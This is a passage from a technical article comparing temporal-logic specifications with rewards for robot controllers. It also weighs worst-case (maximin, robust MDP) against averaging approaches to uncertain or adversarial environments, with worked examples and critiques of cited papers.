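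The product game supplies this memory systematically by running the system in step with the specification's automaton. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that the same construction works for history-dependent rewards in MDPs. If a monitor tracks the relevant history and the controller observes the monitor's state, the controller needs no other memory to maximise the rewards that the monitor encodes.

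With an automaton, step-by-step rewards can reproduce some specifications exactly. For $\Box\neg\text{hazard}\wedge\Diamond\,\text{depot}$, the robot can receive 1 when it first reaches the depot without having entered the hazard, and lose 1 if it later enters the hazard. Without discounting, its total is 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise.

The same approach fails for $\Box\Diamond\,\text{charger}$, because no finite number of visits settles whether a run satisfies it. Suppose each visit earns 1:

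- The total is infinite on every successful run, so the expected total is infinite whether the robot succeeds with probability 0.01 or 0.99.
- The long-run average is 0 for a robot that visits at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, even though it satisfies the formula.
- The discounted sum can be higher for a robot that makes many early visits and then stops than for one that visits rarely but never stops.

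Designers can still construct rewards and discount factors whose maximiser also maximises the satisfaction probability, but one point per visit is not enough.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. This is right for a fixed set of states, but much of the difference disappears when the system's state includes the state of the automaton that tracks the formula.

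### Ranking imperfect controllers

Extra memory does not remove every limit. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a Markov reward can rank all controllers correctly. Every deterministic controller that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. But learning algorithms rarely find the best controller in a complex environment, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect ones they do find.

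Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if it ranks by a fixed weighted sum of those rewards. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot express the goal of putting safety first and using speed only to break ties, or of delivering as fast as possible while keeping the probability of failure below 0.01.

No penalty for failure, however large, puts safety first for every pair of controllers. Suppose the careful plan has a slower variant that also succeeds with probability 0.99 but earns only 9. Compare a robot that always uses this variant with one that uses the original careful plan except once in a thousand deliveries, when it picks the hasty plan, which earns 12. The second robot's expected pay is about 0.99 higher, and its satisfaction probability is only 0.00009 lower. A penalty must exceed about 11,000 to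 rank the slower, slightly safer robot first. If the second robot picks the hasty plan once in a million deliveries, the penalty must exceed about 11 million.

Attitudes to risk are also hard to express through rewards. Skalse and Abate compare a controller that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The second has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the first. Economists model such caution with a utility function in which each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no replacement Markov reward can apply such a function to the original reward's returns in every environment. In this example, the specification "earn at least 5" favours the first controller, which satisfies it with probability 1 rather than 0.5, but the specification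 needs an automaton that keeps a running total.

Specifications share some of the limits of rewards. Skalse and Abate also consider the instruction "always be able to return to the start", which a robot can obey without ever going back. No ordinary reward expresses this instruction across all environments, and neither does any LTL formula, because LTL describes only what happens in a run. With either approach, a designer who knows the environment can mark the states from which return is possible and require the robot to stay in them.

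### Rewarding the margin of success

Some methods turn the specification itself into a graded reward. They use a robustness score, which is positive if a run satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. The size of the score measures the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the specification. For "stay at least one metre from the wall", the score is the robot's smallest distance from the wall minus one metre.

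Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to specifications with a tree structure. Each leaf is a simple temporal formula, such as reaching a target or avoiding a hazard. The branches combine these formulas into sequences, simultaneous requirements, alternatives and repetitions. At each step the controller earns the change in the score so far, and receives an extra penalty while it is violating a safety requirement. The changes add up, so the return of a run equals $U$, its final score minus its safety penalties, plus a constant that depends only on the starting state.

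A high average of $U$ guarantees a certain satisfaction probability. $U$ is at most 0 on a run that violates the specification. On a run that satisfies it, $U$ is at most some maximum $U^*$, which is positive if success with a margin is possible. The average of $U$ is therefore at most $U^*\Pr(\varphi)$, and dividing by $U^*$ gives

$$\Pr(\varphi)\;\ge\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[U]}{U^*}.$$

If the best possible score is 10 and a controller averages 8, it satisfies the specification with probability at least 0.8.

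Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out that the controller with the highest average score may not be the most reliable. Suppose one controller always succeeds with a score of 1, while another scores 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails with a score just below 0. The second averages about 9, so training would select it even though it fails a tenth of the time. Its wide margin on successful runs compensates for its violations on the others, just as the customer's extra payment did for the hasty plan. The bound is also misleading, since it guarantees a success probability of only 0.1 for the controller that never fails.

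This cannot happen when the environment is deterministic and every starting state allows a run with positive $U$. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that, under these conditions, every controller that maximises expected return satisfies the specification with probability 1.

The practical case for robustness scores is that they make learning easier. A payoff of 1 at the end of a successful run tells a beginner nothing until it succeeds by accident. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner compared several training methods on a small grid and in a continuous navigation task, with 20 training runs per method. These are the average fractions of test runs that satisfied the specification:

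| Task | Reward only on success | Robustness score | Robustness score with staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets in order (grid) | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repeated patrol (grid) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Reach a target, avoid obstacles (grid) | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Reach a target, avoid hazards (continuous) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

In staged training, the controller learns parts of the task before the whole. A designer can train on the score because doing so is fast, then measure the finished controller's satisfaction probability separately instead of relying on the loose bound.

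### Degrees of failure and success

Graded rewards can also capture the designer's preferences more accurately than a yes/no specification does. Suppose a car can no longer avoid a collision. Under the specification "never collide", braking and accelerating both have a satisfaction probability of 0, so the target gives no reason to brake. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simple remedy of including the car's speed at impact in the reward. The same problem arises after a minor scrape, because the run has already violated the specification and nothing the car does afterwards affects its score.

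Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal, walking into the fire is no worse than standing still forever, though most people would consider it worse.

Partial success can matter, but a satisfaction probability gives no credit for it. Suppose a robot has ten parcels to deliver. One plan always delivers nine of them, and another delivers all ten with probability 0.1 and none otherwise. For the specification "deliver all ten", the first plan has a satisfaction probability of 0 and the second 0.1, even though the first delivers nine parcels on average and the second only one. The average number delivered is the better score if the parcels are ordinary post, but the satisfaction probability is better if they are parts of a machine that is useless without all ten.

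A specification without a deadline also doesn't distinguish early arrival from late arrival. With a deadline of 100 steps, arriving at step 101 counts the same as never arriving. A reward can instead fall a little with every step of delay.

A designer can recover some of these distinctions by writing several specifications, such as "never collide" and "never collide at more than 10 km/h". But when no controller does best on both, the designer needs weights or priorities again. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, combine rewards and a formula in one problem. They treat performance, smooth motion and fuel use as "soft" aims suited to rewards, and safety as a "hard" requirement suited to a formula.

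Specifications avoid the need to assign a numerical penalty to a violation, but they can be wrong in other ways. The original temporal behaviour trees had an operator for "up to $n$ repetitions" of a task, which made sense for monitoring a system that someone else controls. As a training target, it would be trivial to satisfy, because zero repetitions would count. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner replaced it with an operator that requires a set number of repetitions.

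The parked-car test used by Knox and colleagues would also reveal this mistake. A designer can check whether a run in which the machine does nothing satisfies the specification. Such a run satisfies both "up to five deliveries" and "never enter the hazard", so neither is enough on its own for a robot that is supposed to deliver parcels.

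## Guarding against the worst environment versus averaging over environments

Two designers can agree on a specification and still disagree about which controller is best, because one averages over environments and the other looks only at the worst. In the two-route example, route A succeeds with probability 0.99 if nothing disturbs the robot and 0.40 if something does. For route B the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.85. Suppose that disturbances affect a fraction $q$ of deliveries, whichever route the robot takes. The average satisfaction probabilities are then

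$$\text{A: } 0.99-0.59q,\qquad \text{B: } 0.90-0.05q .$$

If disturbances occur 5% of the time, the average satisfaction probability is 0.9605 on route A and 0.8975 on route B. In 1,000 deliveries, a robot fails about 40 times on route A and about 103 times on route B. The maximin controller takes route B, so it loses about 63 more parcels.

The two averages are equal when $0.09=0.54q$, so the break-even rate is one in six. In general, let $L$ be what the cautious controller loses when nothing disturbs it, and $G$ what it gains when something does. The cautious controller has the better average if

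$$q>\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

Here $L=0.09$ and $G=0.45$.

This calculation is right if the disturbances are pallets that careless workers leave in the aisles. The workers leave them without regard to the robot's route, so last year's records are a good guide to next year. A designer who ignored those records and chose route B should expect the robot to deliver fewer parcels.

### Attack rates depend on the controller

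The calculation assumes that $q$ stays the same when the robot changes its route, but an attacker may respond to the change. Suppose an attack takes some effort, so the attacker acts only if it would lower the robot's chance of success by at least 0.10. An attack on route B lowers it by only 0.05, so the attacker never attacks there, and the records of 10,000 deliveries on route B contain no attacks. A designer who therefore sets $q=0$ expects a success probability of 0.99 on route A and switches to it. An attack on route A lowers the chance of success by 0.59, so the attacker disturbs every delivery, and the robot succeeds with probability 0.40.

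The records were accurate, but they covered only attacks on a robot that used route B. The main argument for the minimum is that an adversary's behaviour depends on the controller, so past attack frequencies do not predict what will happen to a new controller.

Averaging can survive this objection if the designer uses a separate attack rate for each route. Let $q_A$ be the rate that would follow if the robot always took route A, and $q_B$ the rate for route B. Route A has the better average if

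$$q_A<\frac{0.09+0.05\,q_B}{0.59}.$$

The right-hand side lies between 0.15 and 0.24 whatever $q_B$ is, so the designer mostly needs to know how often attackers would strike on route A. A robot that has always used route B has no data on that. A month's trial of route A would supply some, but an attacker who recognises the trial can wait until it ends.

The maximin controller needs no estimate of either rate, but the designer forgoes any benefit from a more accurate picture of the attacker. In this example, the attacker never targets route B, so the robot succeeds there with probability 0.90, although its guarantee is only 0.85.

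### An attacker that holds back

Attack rates can also vary within a single run. In *Secure Planning Against Stealthy Attacks via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2020) studied a robot on a 7-by-9 grid. The robot moves in the commanded direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An attacker who knows both the controller and the intrusion detector can replace any command with another, and tries to ruin the task without being detected.

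The detector looks for anomalies, which are moves that do not match the robot's command. A single anomaly proves little, because the robot slips anyway. Two in a row raise an alarm, and for the next two steps the system can recognise any attack. The controller's specification is a disjunction:

$$\varphi_{\text{win}}=\varphi_{\text{ids}}\vee\varphi_{\text{task}} .$$

The controller wins if it completes its task or if the detection formula $\varphi_{\text{ids}}$ holds. Detecting an attack should not be enough to win, since the attack may already have made the task impossible. Bozkurt and his co-authors therefore wrote $\varphi_{\text{ids}}$ so that it holds only if the attacker attacks again after being detected. They assume that the system disables a detected attacker, so the attacker never attacks again and the robot still has to finish its task.

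In one task, the robot has to keep visiting two cells, b and c, and eventually stay in a safe region for good. Only one cell lies between b and c, but if the robot enters it, the attacker can command "east" twice in a row and push the robot out of the safe region with probability $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. The learned controller takes a long detour instead. On the most likely path, the attacker does nothing in three of the first four cells. An early anomaly would bring the system closer to an alarm, so the attacker saves its interference for cells where it does more damage.

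The attacker also changes its behaviour after an alarm. In another task, where the robot had to avoid a danger zone, the attacker then acted in only five cells, four of them next to the zone. There it accepted certain detection for a 0.8 probability of pushing the robot into the zone.

This is a problem for a controller that averages over environments and updates its probabilities as it goes. Each cell it crossed without an attack would make it more confident that there was no attacker, when the attacker was only waiting for a better moment. Bozkurt and colleagues did not use the same grids to test a controller that ignores attacks, so their results do not show how much the detour helps.

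### Remote possibilities

The idea of judging options by their worst case is much older than its use in control. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald made it a general rule for decisions under uncertainty: choose the option whose worst outcome is best. If "outcome" means what finally happens to the robot, this rule can't choose between the two routes for a single delivery, because the worst outcome on both is the hazard.

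The maximin satisfaction probability applies Wald's rule only to the environment's strategy. It averages over the chance events, whose probabilities the designer knows, for each strategy and then takes the minimum over the environment's strategies. This order matters for the best-known objection to maximin.

The economist John Harsanyi made that objection to John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls argued that people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it would use maximin. Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the principle leads to absurd decisions, and he defended expected utility instead. In his example, someone in New York can have a tedious, badly paid job at home or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, but has to fly there to take it. Anyone who compares only worst outcomes must stay in New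 York, however small the chance that the plane will crash.

If the crash has a known probability of one in ten million and the specification is "start an interesting job and survive the journey", the Chicago option satisfies it with probability 0.9999999 and the New York option with probability 0, so even a maximin controller would fly. Harsanyi's objection does not apply here because chance, not the adversary, decides whether the plane crashes.

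It applies fully if the designer makes the remote event one of the adversary's options. Suppose the roof over route B might collapse, making delivery by that route impossible. If the adversary can choose to collapse the roof, route B guarantees 0 and the robot switches to route A, which guarantees 0.40, even if the designer thinks the chance of collapse is one in a million. If the roof instead collapses at random with that probability, route B guarantees $0.85\times(1-10^{-6})$, or about 0.849999, and the robot stays on route B.

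Treating an event as random instead of as the adversary's choice is reasonable when the cause is rust. It is harder to justify when the cause is a saboteur, because a probability such as "one in a million" is then a guess about how a person will respond to the robot's route.

### Between one probability and none

Often the designer knows something about a probability but not its exact value. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a theory for such cases in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They asked what rules a person's preferences must obey for their choices to maximise the worst-case expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

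Daniel Ellsberg posed the puzzle behind their work. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, but would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains both preferences. If it differs from 0.5, they should prefer to bet on the more likely colour in that urn, and if it is exactly 0.5, the two urns are equally good.

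Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on makes the unknown urn as good as the known one, because the bet then wins with probability 0.5 whatever the urn contains. A mixture of two equally attractive bets can thus be better than either, and under Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion it is never worse.

Standard expected-utility theory rules out any such improvement. Its independence axiom says that if someone prefers $f$ to $g$, mixing both with the same third option $h$ must preserve the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept this only for options $h$ that pay the same in every state of the world, and called the weaker axiom certainty-independence. Together with the usual requirements, such as transitivity and continuity, the two axioms imply that a person ranks options by

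$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)],$$

where $u$ is a utility function and $C$ is a convex set of probability distributions, also called priors. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, their preferences determine $C$ uniquely.

It is easy to see why a constant option changes nothing. If $h$ has utility $c$ in every state, a mixture with weight $\alpha$ on $f$ is worth

$$\min_{p\in C}\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+(1-\alpha)c\big)=\alpha V(f)+(1-\alpha)c ,$$

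so the ranking of $f$ and $g$ stays the same. Suppose a courier whom no attacker can reach takes half of the parcels. That is no reason to change the robot's route for the other half.

With a utility of 1 for satisfying the specification and 0 for violating it, $V$ is a worst-case satisfaction probability. Suppose the attack rate is the same on both routes and the designer knows only its upper limit. These are the resulting guarantees:

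| What the designer knows about the attack rate | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5% | 0.9605 | 0.8975 | A |
| At most 10% | 0.931 | 0.895 | A |
| At most 30% | 0.813 | 0.885 | B |
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.85 | B |

The top row is ordinary averaging, and the bottom row is the maximin satisfaction probability. In the rows between them, only the upper limit affects the choice, which changes when the limit passes one in six. A designer who can justify a limit of 10% gains a great deal by using it. However, the limit has to hold for the controller under consideration, not just for the one that produced the records.

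In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set $C$ comes from a person's preferences, and a large set may reflect poor information or just a cautious temperament. The theorem does not determine which uncertainty sets the designer of a robust MDP should use, so the designer has to choose them on other grounds, such as measurements.

One traditional alternative is to treat unknown cases as equally likely, a rule usually named after Laplace. With "disturbed" and "undisturbed" at 0.5 each, route A scores 0.695 and route B 0.875. But the result depends on how the designer divides up the cases. If the list contains six kinds of quiet day and one kind of attack, the attack gets a probability of one in seven and route A scores higher, even though nothing new is known about the attacker.

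### Minimising regret

Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested a criterion that measures each option against what was possible. The regret of a controller in a given environment is the satisfaction probability of the best controller for that environment minus its own. Minimax regret selects the controller whose largest regret is smallest. In the two-route example the regrets are these:

| Environment | Best possible | Regret on A | Regret on B |
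|---|---|---|---|
| Never disturbs | 0.99 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Always disturbs | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Disturbs only route A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Disturbs only route B | 0.99 | 0 | 0.14 |

If the attacker cannot tell the routes apart, only the first two rows apply, and the largest regret is 0.45 on route A and 0.09 on route B. If the attacker can respond to the route, these values rise to 0.50 and 0.14. Minimax regret selects route B in both cases, as maximin does.

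Randomising can reduce the robot's largest regret, but it can't improve the guaranteed satisfaction probability. Against an attacker who responds to the route, a robot that takes route A about 22% of the time has a largest expected regret of about 0.11, compared with 0.14 if it always takes route B. However, its guaranteed satisfaction probability drops from 0.85 to about 0.75.

The two criteria lead to different choices when caution raises the guarantee only slightly. Suppose route B succeeds with probability 0.60 undisturbed and 0.42 disturbed. Its guarantee is still 0.02 higher than route A's, so maximin selects it, even though its success probability is 0.39 lower than route A's when nobody attacks. The largest regret is now 0.57 on route B and 0.20 on route A, so minimax regret selects route A. Averaging also selects route A unless attacks affect more than 95% of deliveries.

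Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. If an attack disturbs either all routes or none, the largest regret for the same two routes is 0.02 on A and 0.39 on B. Suppose there is also a service tunnel that is normally shut but usually opens during an attack, so that it succeeds with probability 0.10 on quiet days and 0.90 under attack. The tunnel raises the best success probability available under attack to 0.90, so the largest regret becomes 0.50 on route A, 0.48 on route B and 0.89 in the tunnel. The robot therefore switches from A to B, even though it doesn't use the tunnel. Under maximin or averaging, adding the tunnel would not change how A and B compare.

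### Drones under attack

The gain from a maximin controller in a larger problem has to be calculated. Niu and Clark modelled a delivery drone on a grid with 400 cells. It had to visit three destinations in a fixed order, return home and stay there, without hitting an obstacle. The attacker could add a false control signal up to two-thirds as strong as the real one.

From eight starting points, the maximin policy succeeded with probabilities between 0.49 and 0.90, averaging 0.65. A policy designed as if there were no attacker succeeded with probabilities between 0.17 and 0.61, averaging 0.37. The maximin policy's probability of success was higher at every starting point, by 0.20 to 0.32.

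The maximin policy's better result is expected, because by definition it has the highest guarantee of all the policies considered. The size of the gap is more informative, but Niu and Clark use a different symbol for the attacker that the second policy faced and never define it. This attacker may not be the most damaging one for that policy. If it isn't, the most damaging attacker would push the second policy's success rate even lower. The true gap between the two guarantees is therefore at least as large as the one they report.

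In a second study, the drone had to patrol three places indefinitely while hitting as few obstacles as possible on each round. Each violation carried a penalty of 20. The average penalty was 23.90 for the policy that took the attacker into account and 40.52 for the one that did not, a reduction of 41%. (Niu and Clark report an improvement of 28.67%, which does not follow from these figures.) They also observe that the more resilient drone uses more control effort to avoid obstacles.

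Neither study includes a test without an attacker, so we don't know how much the maximin policy loses in peaceful conditions. With an average gain of 0.29 in the delivery task, the break-even attack rate is about 15% if that loss is 0.05, and under 2% if it is 0.005. A drone operator who expects few attacks would want to know which figure is closer to the actual loss.

Niu (2022), in *Secure Control for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, repeats the drone figures and adds a somewhat more relevant example, a system of two water tanks. The controller had to raise both water levels to at least 0.3 and bring them within 0.1 of each other before a deadline. A controller that ignored the attacker met the specification without an attack but failed under attack. The attack-aware controller met it under attack, but Niu does not show a run of that controller without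 an attack.

### A pedestrian who may or may not cross

*Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments with Temporal Logic* (Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli, 2012) solves both the worst-case and the averaging problem for the same system, so its results give some figures for how much is lost by guarding against the worst case. The system is a car that has to reach the end of a road without hitting a pedestrian. The pedestrian intends either to cross or to stay on the pavement, and the car cannot observe which. It assigns a probability to each intention and updates these probabilities as it observes the pedestrian. The longer the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the lower the probability of a crossing.

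In the average problem, the pedestrian's movements follow the probabilities in the belief. In the worst-case problem, an adversary can switch the pedestrian's intention at every step to any intention with positive probability in the belief. Designing the worst-case controller therefore requires only the set of possible intentions, not their probabilities. Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli warn that planning for every possible pedestrian behaviour can be too conservative, and can even leave a specification that no controller can satisfy.

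The highest average probability of success was 0.9454, and the highest worst-case probability was 0.9033. The worst-case policy was slightly more aggressive: it accelerated in two situations where the other policy slowed down, both with the pedestrian still on the pavement ahead. This is probably because the car also has to reach the end of the road. On the average model the pedestrian is certain to cross eventually, so the car can wait and still get there. An adversary can keep the pedestrian on the pavement forever, so a car that waits for a crossing may never arrive.

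Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli did not score either policy on the other's criterion, but their figures bound one of the two missing results, the worst-case policy's success probability on the average model. Random switching according to the belief is one of the behaviours the adversary could have chosen, so the worst-case policy must succeed with probability at least 0.9033 on the average model. No policy averages more than 0.9454, so the worst-case policy falls at most 0.042 short of the best possible average.

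The same argument works whenever the adversary could have produced the average environment. If $a^*$ is the highest average satisfaction probability and $v$ is the maximin value, a maximin controller loses at most $a^*-v$ on average. For the delivery robot with attacks 5% of the time, this limit is $0.9605-0.85=0.1105$, and the actual loss is 0.063. A designer can calculate the limit before building anything. A controller that maximises the average has no matching limit, and its worst-case satisfaction probability can be 0 even when its average is close to 1.

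## How much power the modelled adversary has

The value depends on which environment strategies the designer includes in the model. Adding a strategy can lower the value, as the collapsing roof did in the two-route example, but cannot raise it.

If the modelled adversary can do more than the real environment, the guarantee still holds, but it may be needlessly low and may lead the designer to choose a worse controller. If the modelled adversary can do less, the guarantee may be false. Most of the excess caution in worst-case designs comes from making the adversary too powerful, often through modelling choices that look like technical details.

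### Whether the attacker sees the move

The attacker in the two-route example sees which route the robot has taken before it acts. Suppose instead that it has a single pallet and must leave it on one of the routes before the robot sets out. The robot doesn't know where the pallet is. These are the probabilities of success:

| | Pallet on route A | Pallet on route B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes A | 0.40 | 0.99 |
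| Robot takes B | 0.90 | 0.85 |

If the robot takes route A with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $0.90-0.50p$ when the pallet is on A and $0.85+0.14p$ when it is on B. The smaller of these probabilities is highest when they are equal, which gives $p=5/64$ and a guarantee of about 0.861. The attacker can prevent any robot from exceeding this figure by putting the pallet on route A with probability $14/64$.

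Tossing a coin did not help when the attacker could see the route, but it adds 0.011 to the guarantee now that the attacker cannot. If the attacker has two pallets, it blocks both routes and the value returns to 0.85, even though the attacker still cannot see the robot.

Niu and Clark give an example meant to show a much larger gain. A robot has to move one step to the right, and at each time step the controller and the attacker both choose "move" or "stay". An attacker who sees the controller's choice can always pick the opposite, so the robot never moves. Niu and Clark argue that if both choose at the same time, a controller that tosses a fair coin moves the robot with probability 0.5 at each step and so eventually succeeds with probability 1.

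This is wrong under the rules they give. The robot moves only if both sides choose "move", so an attacker who always chooses "stay" stops it in either case. The argument works if the robot moves whenever the two choices match. A fair coin matches the attacker's choice with probability 0.5 whatever that choice is, so the robot is still stuck after $n$ steps with probability $2^{-n}$. With this correction, the value is 1 when the moves are simultaneous and 0 when the attacker sees the controller's choice first.

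A robot that can receive commands on either of two radio channels is in much the same position if an attacker can jam only one channel at a time. The guarantee of 1 holds even if the attacker knows that the robot picks its channel by tossing a coin, as long as the result of each toss stays secret. It also depends on the attacker's speed, because an attacker that can find the active channel and jam it before the command gets through is in effect moving second.

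A designer who is unsure about either point can let the adversary move second in the model. The resulting guarantee is safe because an attacker who sees the controller's move can always ignore it, but the guarantee is useless in this example.

### The size and shape of the uncertainty sets

In a robust MDP, each state-action pair has an uncertainty set, which contains the probability distributions over next states that the adversary may choose. Suilen and colleagues describe two common kinds of set. One gives every transition probability its own interval. The other limits the sum of the absolute errors in the distribution's individual probabilities.

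A bound on the error in each estimate can leave the adversary much more power than a bound on the total error. Suppose an action has ten possible outcomes, five good and five bad, each with an estimated probability of 0.10. If every estimate can be off by 0.02, the adversary can move 0.02 from each good outcome to a bad one, which lowers the probability of a good outcome from 0.50 to 0.40. If the total error across all ten estimates is at most 0.04, the adversary can move only 0.02 in total, which lowers the probability to 0.48.

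For specifications without a deadline, it also matters whether an interval includes 0. For example, suppose a door opens with some unknown probability each time the robot pushes it. If this probability is at least 0.001, a robot that keeps pushing gets through with probability 1. If it can be 0, the adversary can keep the door shut forever, and the value is 0. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) requires a positive lower limit for every transition that can happen at all. The requirement is meant to keep the calculation manageable, but it also rules out this adversary. Whether it is justified depends on whether the real door could be impossible to open.

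He and Parker's games contain an opponent as well as uncertain probabilities, and the two sides move simultaneously. When the players' aims are directly opposed, the uncertain probabilities take whatever values help the controller's opponent. He and Parker can therefore treat the opponent and the uncertainty as one adversary and solve an ordinary two-player game, which takes about as long as when the probabilities are known exactly. The resulting guarantee holds even if every measurement error favours the attacker.

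### One unknown treated as many

Most methods for robust MDPs assume rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice in one place does not restrict its choice in another. In the strongest version, called $(s,a)$-rectangularity, the overall uncertainty set is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action:

$$\mathcal U=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal U_{(s,a)}.$$

This is reasonable if the unknown probabilities have separate causes, but many share a cause. A worn tyre, for example, affects a robot in every aisle.

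A constructed example shows what can go wrong. A warehouse floor has an unknown slope that makes a robot drift left with probability $\theta$ and right with probability $1-\theta$ each time it tries to dock. The designer knows only that $\theta$ is fixed and lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The robot has two attempts. An approach from the north succeeds if the robot drifts left, and one from the south if it drifts right.

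A sensible plan is to try once from each side. Both attempts fail with probability $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is at most 0.25, so the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.75. No plan can guarantee more, because if $\theta=0.5$ every attempt succeeds with probability 0.5.

Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, the adversary can choose a new $\theta$ for each approach. It makes the robot drift right on the approach from the north and left on the approach from the south. Each approach then succeeds with probability 0.1, so the robot succeeds at least once in two approaches with probability $1-0.9^2=0.19$.

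The rectangular model also gives good and bad plans the same guarantee. Approaching twice from the north does guarantee only 0.19, because the floor may slope the wrong way, but the model assigns 0.19 to every two-attempt plan and so provides no reason to try the other side. After ten attempts, the rectangular guarantee is about 0.65, while a robot that alternates sides on a fixed floor succeeds with probability at least 0.999.

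A weaker assumption, $s$-rectangularity, allows links between actions in the same state but not between states. In the docking example, the adversary then picks a new $\theta$ before each attempt, but the same $\theta$ applies to both approaches. What this achieves depends on timing:

| What the adversary chooses | Guarantee | A plan that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| A new $\theta$ for each attempt, after seeing the approach | 0.19 | Any |
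| A new $\theta$ for each attempt, before the robot picks an approach | 0.75 | Toss a fair coin before each attempt |
| One $\theta$ for the whole run | 0.75 | Try once from each side |

Suilen and colleagues note that work on $s$-rectangular sets often leaves the timing implicit, and they give a similar example with rewards. Raising a single unknown probability, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9, makes one action better and the other worse. If the adversary sees the agent's action before setting the probability, the agent can expect a reward of 55. If the adversary doesn't see the action first, its best choice is 0.5, and the expected reward is 75.

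The rectangular adversary is strong mainly because it can treat different state-action pairs as unrelated, rather than because it can change its choices over time. Suilen and colleagues cite a result by Iyengar that, for $(s,a)$-rectangular sets and strategies that depend only on the current state, the value is the same whether the adversary can change its choice each time the robot returns to a state or has to repeat its earlier choice. In the docking example, the adversary can use 0.1 for every approach from the north and 0.9 for every approach from the south, without ever changing either number.

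### The price of keeping the link

Removing rectangularity makes the model more accurate but harder to solve. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) describes this trade-off for discounted rewards, where giving the adversary less freedom to choose separately makes the result less conservative but the problem harder.

Even checking a given controller can be hard. For discounted rewards and convex uncertainty sets, Suilen and colleagues report that computing a controller's worst-case return takes polynomial time under either kind of rectangularity. Without rectangularity the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance.

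The best controller also becomes more complicated as rectangularity weakens. Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, a fixed table of actions is enough. Under $s$-rectangularity with convex sets, the controller may have to randomise. Without rectangularity, it may also need to remember the past, because what happened in one aisle is evidence about the next.

The extra work is not always necessary. A rectangular adversary can do everything that an adversary with a single $\theta$ can do, so the rectangular value is a lower bound. If that bound is high enough for the application, the designer can stop there. If the floor changes between attempts, for example because of repeated oil spills, the rectangular model may be the right one.

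### A fixed environment that the controller can identify

Multiple-environment MDPs keep the link by having the designer list a finite number of complete models with the same states and actions. The adversary picks one before the run starts and cannot switch later. The controller does not know which model the adversary picked, but it can learn from what happens. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) stresses that the controller has to act well in every candidate environment until it has identified the right one.

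*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a 52-card pack that is missing one card. The controller can draw a random card, look at it and put it back any number of times, and it wins if it then names the missing card. A controller that waits until it has seen 51 different cards wins with probability 1, after about 230 draws on average. If the adversary could change the missing card at every step, as a rectangular model would allow, it could make every guess wrong, and the value would be 0.

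In a second version, the pack contains an extra copy of one card, and the controller has to name the duplicate. It can draw many times and name the card it has drawn most often, but there is always some chance that this card is the wrong one. With enough draws, the controller can bring its probability of naming the right card arbitrarily close to 1, but it cannot reach 1.

Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, use a smaller pack with two cards of one type and one of the other. A controller that names the type it has drawn most often is right with probability 0.67 after one draw, 0.74 after three and 0.79 after five, whichever type has two cards. A controller that has to answer before drawing can guarantee 0.5 only by guessing at random. Chatterjee and colleagues note that randomisation is necessary in general when the value is below 1,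 while a deterministic strategy is enough to reach or approach a value of 1.

The list of candidates has to be complete. Suppose the designer in the docking example lists only the two extreme floors, $\theta=0.1$ and $\theta=0.9$. Trying once from each side fails with probability 0.09 on both, so the guarantee appears to be 0.91. On a floor with $\theta=0.5$, which is not on the list, the same plan succeeds with probability only 0.75, so the worst case in an interval of floors is not always at one of its ends.

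If the environment is drawn at random from a known prior, a controller can maximise its average satisfaction probability. Bordais and Raskin also prove that the worst-case value equals the lowest that this highest average can be over all priors. For the two extreme floors, the least favourable prior gives each a probability of 0.5. The highest average under that prior is 0.91, the same as the guarantee.

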